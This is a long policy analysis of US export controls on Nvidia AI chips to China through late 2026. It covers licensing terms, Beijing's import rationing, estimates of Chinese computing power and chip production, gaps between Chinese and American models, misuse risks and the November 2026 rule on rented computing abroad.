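The January 2026 rule turned this opening into a licensing policy. Besides the TPP ceiling of 21,000, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 GB per second, so that a chip like the H20, with low processing power but high memory bandwidth, could not qualify on its TPP alone. The H200 is under both ceilings and the B300 is over both. Exporters of qualifying chips also had to meet conditions on supply, testing and customers.

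The first conditions concerned supply. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for users in the United States. For each chip model, it could send China at most half the total computing power it had shipped to American customers since the model's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, for instance, China could have received up to 500,000. The cap grows with cumulative American sales, so it is loosest for models that have been on the market for years.

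An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States had to test a sample from every shipment. The tests confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows, but they do not track where the chips go afterwards.

BIS relied on checks by the buyer, which had to explain how it would screen its users and secure the building. The exporter also had to list any remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, and confirm that no military or intelligence user would get access.

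Buyers that rent out computing also could not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence without BIS's approval. Read literally, this could stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and has published many open-weight models, from releasing a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS did not discuss open-weight models in the rule, so it may not have intended this.

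BIS promised to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but did not explain how it would inspect a data centre in China. The conditions probably limit the number and power of the chips much better than they keep the Chinese army from using them.

### Beijing's restrictions on buying

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases well before the H200 became available. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports. In January 2026, Reuters reported that customs had told its agents not to let the H200 in.

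According to Nvidia's annual report, the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, even those designed to comply with American rules. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising Nvidia's filing, reports that Chinese antitrust regulators also reached a preliminary finding against the company. They found that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking firm, by supplying degraded products to comply with US controls. Because the United States allowed Nvidia to sell only such products in China, complying with US controls put the company at legal risk there.

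Beijing later shifted from discouraging purchases to rationing them. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, must approve every H200 purchase. Regulators told buyers to keep most of their American-licensed chips in Hong Kong, off the mainland. The Information reported in July 2026 that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, and that Beijing wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

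These terms suggest that Beijing's main reason for limiting imports was to reduce dependence on American technology, the motive that Reuters gave in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Rationing lets companies import chips for the work that Chinese processors do worst and leaves the rest of the market to domestic suppliers. If officials believed that the chips had backdoors, it would be odd to approve them for training China's best models.

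### How many H200s were licensed and delivered

The American licences allowed far more chips than China took. Washington granted the first in February 2026, for what Nvidia called small amounts, and by May it had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Financial Times reported that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, which would make about a million in total. The Information's report suggested that China could approve fewer than 200,000.

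Deliveries were smaller still. In July a US trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity had shipped. ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 chips each in the following weeks, and by early November several large Chinese internet companies had about that many. Intermediaries also brought in small numbers. Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to import them, two people told Reuters.

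Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the reported deliveries. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, somewhat more than the reported number. The difference may be because the price was higher, the press missed some buyers, or Nvidia counted some chips as sold while they were still in Hong Kong. That quarter's revenue cannot include most of the stockpile, which would be worth $18 billion at the same price. The best estimate is that several tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached the mainland by November, a small fraction of what the United States had permitted.

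On 17 November Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The Hong Kong stockpile is one likely explanation, since Nvidia has little reason to send more chips to a warehouse if Beijing will not let them leave. Nvidia also had political reasons for caution. The same day, it announced a new board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops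 Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

In August, well before the change of leadership, Nvidia assumed it would earn nothing from data-centre processors in China in the coming quarter, but then sold $2.4 billion of them. Leaving China out of the next forecast was therefore nothing new. Halting shipments while it still had licences and willing customers was a bigger step, and the timing suggests that the turmoil at the company played some part.

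### The argument that sales keep China dependent

In July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Huang made a milder version of this argument for years, and in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

AI developers depend on Nvidia mostly because of its software. They write their programs with Nvidia's tools, and moving to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. The more people use a set of tools, the better the tools get, which draws in more users. Nvidia argues in its annual report that being shut out of China has already helped its competitors build larger "developer and customer ecosystems" to challenge it worldwide.

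The argument works only if Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips and that preference decides what they use. There is good evidence that they prefer them. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China (roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server), about three times its price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in the quarter. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said in ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) that Chinese AI firms were "still heavily dependent" on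 Nvidia's best chips.

This evidence both helps and hurts Nvidia's case, however. If buyers are still this eager after four years of controls, a few years without the best chips evidently do not end demand for Nvidia's products, and selling now is less urgent.

The argument's other premise is much weaker, because Chinese companies cannot choose freely. As long as Beijing limits H200s to training and steers inference towards domestic chips, Chinese chipmakers keep a protected market where they can earn money, gain users and improve their software. American sales on those terms fill a gap in China's supply but do little to slow the development of substitutes. The United States also showed in April 2025 that it could suddenly cut off a chip after Chinese companies had built systems around it. Any government would see that as a reason to have an alternative ready, and an American minister's description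 of the goal as addiction probably strengthened the case.

I would give the argument more weight if Beijing lifted its limits and Chinese developers then abandoned domestic chips, but so far Beijing has done the opposite.

### The argument that each chip strengthens a rival

Opponents of the sales reply that China is short of computing power, so any chip sold there helps it. The prices support this argument, as do remarks by Martin Lau, Tencent's president. In November 2026, after new American limits on renting chips abroad, he said that everyone in China had less advanced computing to work with and that Tencent's next models would probably take longer to train.

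Measured by total processing performance (TPP), 600,000 H200s are equivalent to about 158,000 B300s, enough for a very large training cluster. The number that seems to have arrived is closer to 50,000, equivalent to about 13,000 B300s. The licensed sales have therefore added only modestly to China's computing power so far, more because of Beijing's decisions than Washington's. If Chinese officials change their minds, the chips in Hong Kong could cross the border quickly, perhaps without any further American decision.

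The stockpile is also relevant to IFP's argument that making chips for China displaces better chips for other buyers. Nvidia may well have used production lines that its newer chips did not need. But high-bandwidth memory is scarce, and several hundred thousand chips' worth of it was sitting unused. By capacity, the memory in 600,000 H200s would have been enough for about 290,000 B300s.

Much of Congress has sided with the opponents. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected to the return of the H20 in July 2025 because, he said, it was far better than what Chinese firms could make themselves. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia complained that it would restrict the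 administration and could let private citizens overturn its licensing decisions. Congress left the measure out of the final defence law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a separate bill to let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales.

American AI companies are divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling such chips to China was a big mistake, and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act. Sam Altman of OpenAI was more doubtful about controls in general. He told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that they did not work, since China could build its own factories or find other workarounds. None of these companies is neutral, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese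 developers, and Amazon and Microsoft would have had first access to any chips that Nvidia could not export.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

Nvidia (2025) reported that, in the quarter when the H20 licence requirement took effect, it had sold $4.6 billion of the chips before the requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use, and forecast that it would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. Its gross margin was 61%, and would have been 71.3% without the charge. Nvidia later sold some of the leftover H20s outside China.

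Its total revenue from China fell much less than these figures might suggest. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a table in its annual accounts, gives sales to customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

| Year ending in January | China revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

The figures include sales of gaming cards and other products that the controls affect less. Sales are also classified by where the customer is headquartered, and a Chinese server maker may sell its machines abroad. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power China received, but a reasonable one to how much Nvidia depends on Chinese customers.

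That dependence matters for the industry's second argument, that Chinese sales pay for American research. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports that research and development took 9.9% of revenue in the year to January 2025 and 8.6% the following year. Research spending rose 44%, from about $12.9 billion to $18.6 billion, while revenue from China fell by a fifth. Operating profit in the second year was $130 billion, seven times the research budget.

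By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, and licensed sales of Hopper chips to China made up 2% of it. For Nvidia, the argument that chipmakers need Chinese sales to fund research therefore fails, at least during the AI boom. It could become relevant again if demand elsewhere weakened and factories had spare capacity.

Smaller suppliers may fare worse. The best evidence comes from a study of the early controls, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses supply-chain data to identify American firms whose Chinese customers came under US export controls, and compares them with similar American firms before and after the announcements. It measures the stock market reaction using abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does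 not explain.

The affected suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value, an average of $857 million each and $130 billion in total. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. Bank lending to the suppliers, their profits and their employment also fell.

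Share prices reflect what investors expected in the weeks around an announcement, and a few very large companies can dominate a total measured in dollars. The results for customers and employment are stronger evidence. They cover a broad range of suppliers, mostly before the surge in demand for AI chips, when a firm that lost a Chinese buyer could not count on finding another. Nvidia's experience since 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what a maker of ordinary components or factory equipment would lose under similar rules.

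## Chinese AI developers under the controls

Whether the controls justify their cost to American suppliers depends largely on how much they have held back Chinese AI. By late 2026 Chinese companies had a small share of the world's AI computing power, and China's factories could not make enough chips to change that soon. Yet most independent evaluations that year put the best Chinese models only about four to eight months behind the best American ones.

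### How much computing power China has

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same processor as the H100.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divided estimated chip sales among owners using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. For China, it counted only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and left out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

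ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to include everything:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
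| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counts worldwide. The legal imports and Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's estimate alone come to about 1.16 million, or 6% of the world total, so the two estimates differ mostly because of what they include.

The figures for smuggling and renting are the weakest. For smuggling, ChinaTalk assigned a range of plausible values to each unknown and ran a simulation that drew from those ranges 200,000 times. Its median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents. News of a single alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips then raised the median by 30%, to 312,000.

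Two other figures make the total somewhat more credible. A second ChinaTalk author estimated it from the computing needed to train and run China's models, and also got roughly 2.8 million. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit numbers, as earlier Chinese totals did, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with 1.8 million for ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China.

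All these figures measure rated speed. They count the H20 as only 0.15 of an H100, which understates its strength in inference. They probably overstate Chinese chips, because immature software keeps those chips further below their rated speed than Nvidia's.

### What limits Chinese chip production

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, the share reaches only 6%.

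Forecasts of Huawei's output vary a good deal, and they don't all count the same thing. The Wall Street Journal reported 1.5 million chips for 2026, while KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025) gave a target of up to 1.6 million dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. Huawei's recent Ascend chips have two processor dies each, so that target would make only about 800,000 chips.

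Yield, the share of dies that work, is one limit. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and has to print fine patterns in several passes on older ones, which costs time and causes defects. In a simple model, the yield for a die of area $A$ with $D$ defects per unit of area is

$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

Huawei's 910C, its best chip in 2025, used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At an illustrative defect rate of 0.2 per square centimetre, 26% of such dies would work. The newer Ascend 950 uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, and 45% of those would work at the same defect rate. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to increase the share that work, although this leaves less silicon in each chip. The 950 is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

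SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged processor, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

High-bandwidth memory currently limits China's production of AI chips more than processor manufacturing does. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculated that making the Ascend chips in its baseline forecast would take at most 20,000. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its export in December 2024, but Epoch expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026.

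Epoch forecasts that about 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use slower, more ordinary memory. Another 430,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 will use stacks from a newer smuggled supply. Only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Huawei intends the chips with slower memory for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt, which needs more calculation and less data transfer than writing the answer.

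Huawei also used foreign dies in its Ascend processors. It had got round the controls to stockpile over 2.9 million made by TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder. The growth from about 507,000 Ascends in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025 therefore came partly from Huawei using up that stock.

For Huawei's output with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch splits Nvidia's lead into two ratios: how much more usable memory Nvidia has, and how much more computing power it gets from each gigabyte. In 2026 these are about 73 and 2.7, and in 2028 about 11 and 9:

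$$73 \times 2.7 \approx 200, \qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100.$$

China's memory makers are thus expected to catch up quickly, while Huawei's processors fall further behind. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, is probably the second-largest Chinese supplier. ChinaTalk estimates that it had sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. In September 2026 Alibaba introduced the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China, but the new design does not solve the shortage of parts. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. Adding up every company's target would therefore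 overstate what China can make.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best evidence on models comes from evaluators who run their own tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and a newer model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models' skill at cyberattacks, and *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported the results. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index.

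| Evaluator | Chinese models | Distance behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | best at each date | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

CAISI's method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task, so that the chance of success is

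$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}.$$

It then rescales the abilities so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds, so it would solve roughly 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. CAISI has a stake in the findings, since it is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, but UK AISI and Epoch found gaps similar to the one CAISI reported.

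Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. Business Today (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. The gap is very unlikely to have tripled and then halved within months, so these figures must come from different measures. Percentage gaps also look small on tests where every good model scores near the maximum. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics test, but 44% to 78% on a private programming test.

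The strongest challenge to these estimates was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3 also did much worse than the best American models on cyberattack tests.

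In November, Alibaba said its new Qwen4-Max had beaten both Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026). TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 43 on Artificial Analysis's general index, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both results can be right, since the first covers only coding.

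The gap depends heavily on the task. Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese analysis based mainly on user reports and adoption data, found that Chinese models were close to Western ones on short tasks and Chinese-language tasks, but one to two years from catching up on long, complex programming work. UK AISI found a somewhat larger gap on long simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks. The gap on narrow cyber tasks was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and has since shrunk.

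Some of China's progress may also come directly from American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). This technique, called distillation, trains one model on the output of another, which saves computing because the other model's developer has already done much of the work. A short lag therefore does not prove that Chinese developers could have made the same progress on their own with the same chips.

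### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese companies' complaints are mostly about training models. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports what two of them told investors in the week the November 2026 rule took effect. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, saw no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly does inference and can run it on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, expected slower training of its next models and predicted that the controls would speed up the growth of China's chip industry.

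Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the rule would affect products and services over the next year. Revenue growth in Alibaba's cloud business, 53% in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. But he said T-Head's current chips could support the training of very large models. Both statements can be true if the chips are good enough but in short supply, and Wu expected production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028. He also had a commercial reason to praise the chips, because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

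DeepSeek says less in public, but its technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training computation than leading closed models had. The company had tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's chips.

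Other developers have since had more success training on Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. The analyst Paul Triolo said this would have been "inconceivable" in October 2022. LongCat 2.0 shows that such training is possible, but not that it is as fast or cheap as training on Nvidia's chips.

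### Do the controls work, or do they speed up self-reliance?

Supporters of the controls can point out that China has perhaps a seventh of the world's AI computing power, that Chinese executives blame the rules for delays, and that every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. Critics reply that a lag of four to eight months is a small gain from four years of controls. They argue that the shortage has led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

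The short lag is weaker evidence for the critics than it appears, because even a large gap in chips translates into a fairly short delay when AI is improving fast. Suppose American developers have six times as much computing power as Chinese ones, roughly what ChinaTalk's total implies, and both know the same methods. Suppose also that hardware and methods together make the frontier's effective computing power grow twelvefold a year. The lag in years would then be

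$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 12} \approx 0.72,$$

or nearly nine months. Doubling China's computing power would shorten it to about five. With fourfold growth the original lag would be more than fifteen months, so the result depends a lot on the assumed rate. National totals also reveal little about how much computing any single developer can devote to training. Still, a lag of about the observed size is what one could expect even if chips matter a great deal.

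The claim about efficiency also has some support, but the savings are modest. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task, about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. American developers can also adopt efficient methods once others publish them, and they have more chips to use them on.

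Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Chinese companies would probably have bought many more Nvidia chips and trained larger models, but American companies might have had fewer chips, and Huawei would have found it harder to win customers. Chinese developers also trained on chips they had bought before each new rule, smuggled in or rented abroad, so the models of 2026 do not show what tight controls would do.

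China's drive for its own chips began before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 Beijing set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry, and in 2018 Huawei released the first version of CANN, the software for programming its Ascend chips. The United States then restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC the following year. Some of Huawei's urgency is therefore a response to these earlier American controls, which were aimed at the company itself.

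Memory is the most promising case of Chinese production speeding up after a particular US control. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was devoting about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, a year after the United States restricted exports of such memory. SemiAnalysis expects that figure to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The timing is consistent with the control having prompted the expansion, but a worldwide shortage gave CXMT reason to expand anyway. Beijing's limits on purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 would also have helped Chinese suppliers regardless of what Washington did.

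The controls are most likely slowing Chinese AI now while strengthening the Chinese chip industry, which may one day make them ineffective. That industry is starting from a very low base. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, Huawei produces 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030, only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. On those numbers, the controls would remain largely effective for the rest of the decade. That forecast could be wrong if Chinese developers, working closely with Huawei on its chips, improve Huawei's software faster than expected. Epoch notes that these developers still choose Nvidia's hardware when they can get it.

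### Do limits on computing prevent misuse?

The misuse argument needs separate evidence, because a country far behind in total computing power can still have plenty for a particular harmful purpose. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster, but running one copy takes far less computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Ten H200s can hold that, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would leave room for working data.

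One copy of Kimi K3 may be enough to do damage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if somebody gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and included a deliberate route through the network, so a real attack would be harder.

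Attackers can use AI without owning any chips. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed American model, in attacks on about thirty organisations. The group gained access through ordinary accounts. Chip controls on China do not prevent this kind of access.

The known military cases also involve modest amounts of computing. Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. Later that year it reported that researchers linked to the army had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military use. That version could run on a single data-centre chip. Public tenders and papers would not reveal secret programmes, so the army could still be using a large cluster somewhere, but these cases suggest that much useful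 military work needs far less computing than that.

The case for the controls is stronger for surveillance, because watching millions of people means running models constantly. The New York Times reported in 2020 that a supercomputing centre in Urumqi, built with Intel and Nvidia chips, was processing police surveillance in Xinjiang. But Chinese authorities had built that system years before the first AI chip controls, when they could buy the chips legally. Recognising faces also takes much smaller models than those behind today's chatbots. The controls may make it more expensive to read everybody's messages with large language models. They came too late to prevent mass surveillance by camera, and Chinese chips can now do much of that work.

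Computing limits therefore probably reduce the scale of misuse more than they prevent it. A government or gang that wants thousands of copies of a model attacking different targets at once needs thousands of chips, or the money to rent them, while someone planning a single attack doesn't need that many.

Open-weight models weaken the argument further, since people in countries with no restrictions on chips can run them too. Chinese open models made up about 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year before its 2026 report, according to Huxiu. Built-in safeguards offer little protection after release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in tests that asked it to build software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals.

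Chip controls can delay the release of open-weight models that are good at cyberattacks, because a developer with fewer chips will probably take longer to train one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the controls presumably account for part of that gap. A delay of a few months is useful if software companies use stronger closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something comparable. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because new defences against them take years to develop.

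The delay also depends on what developers publish. Alibaba, long one of the main suppliers of open-weight models, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November 2026 and promised smaller Qwen4 models soon. If its Chinese rivals also withheld the weights of their best models, that would probably do more to keep dangerous abilities from small groups than tightening chip controls further.

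## The November 2026 rule on rented computing in South-East Asia and Brazil

If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, rented chips abroad give Chinese companies more AI computing power than any other single source. Renting them was mostly lawful until November 2026. A company in Beijing that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent thousands of them in Malaysia, as long as the data centre's owner was not Chinese. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for much of this renting anywhere outside the United States. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the company receiving them is American.

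### Why renting was lawful

Someone who rents a server over the internet receives no goods, software or technical information from the United States, only the results of calculations. Before anyone was training large language models, BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations. It gave this advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

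Officials and lawmakers took years to close the gap. BIS asked the public for ideas in October 2023, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access explicitly under export law. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that by August the government was considering its own limits.

The November rule regulates the chips and does not treat renting them out as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing to Chinese companies. If a data centre takes on such customers later, the change of use counts as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence for it. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the older opinions still apply in part, but much more narrowly.

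Chips that were already serving Chinese customers pose a harder legal problem. Their operators must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Such restrictions could cut off their supply of new chips, which may be a more effective penalty than a fine, since a data centre that cannot buy new processors will not stay competitive for long. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be challenged. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treated their old contracts as violations.

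### How much Chinese companies rent

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that Chinese companies had access to computing power equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, and that this would reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), ServerNews' Russian summary of the study, attributes about 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total to chips rented abroad. Rented chips would therefore grow from 22% to 32% of the total and supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents added.

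IFP estimated the computing power available to Chinese companies in 2027 by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. It expected American designs to provide about 65% of the total, or 5.7 million H100-equivalents. If nearly all the rented chips are American designs, which seems likely, about half of that American-designed computing power would be outside China.

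IFP's current total is much higher than ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, but still within ChinaTalk's 90% range. Their estimates for renting are close, at about a million each. This agreement is limited evidence that the figure is right, because rental contracts are private and both estimates may depend on the same few reports of large deals. The 2027 figure was forecast before the rule, so it includes data centres that developers may now never build. IFP used the study to call for tighter limits on remote access.

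### Megaspeed and the scale of diversion

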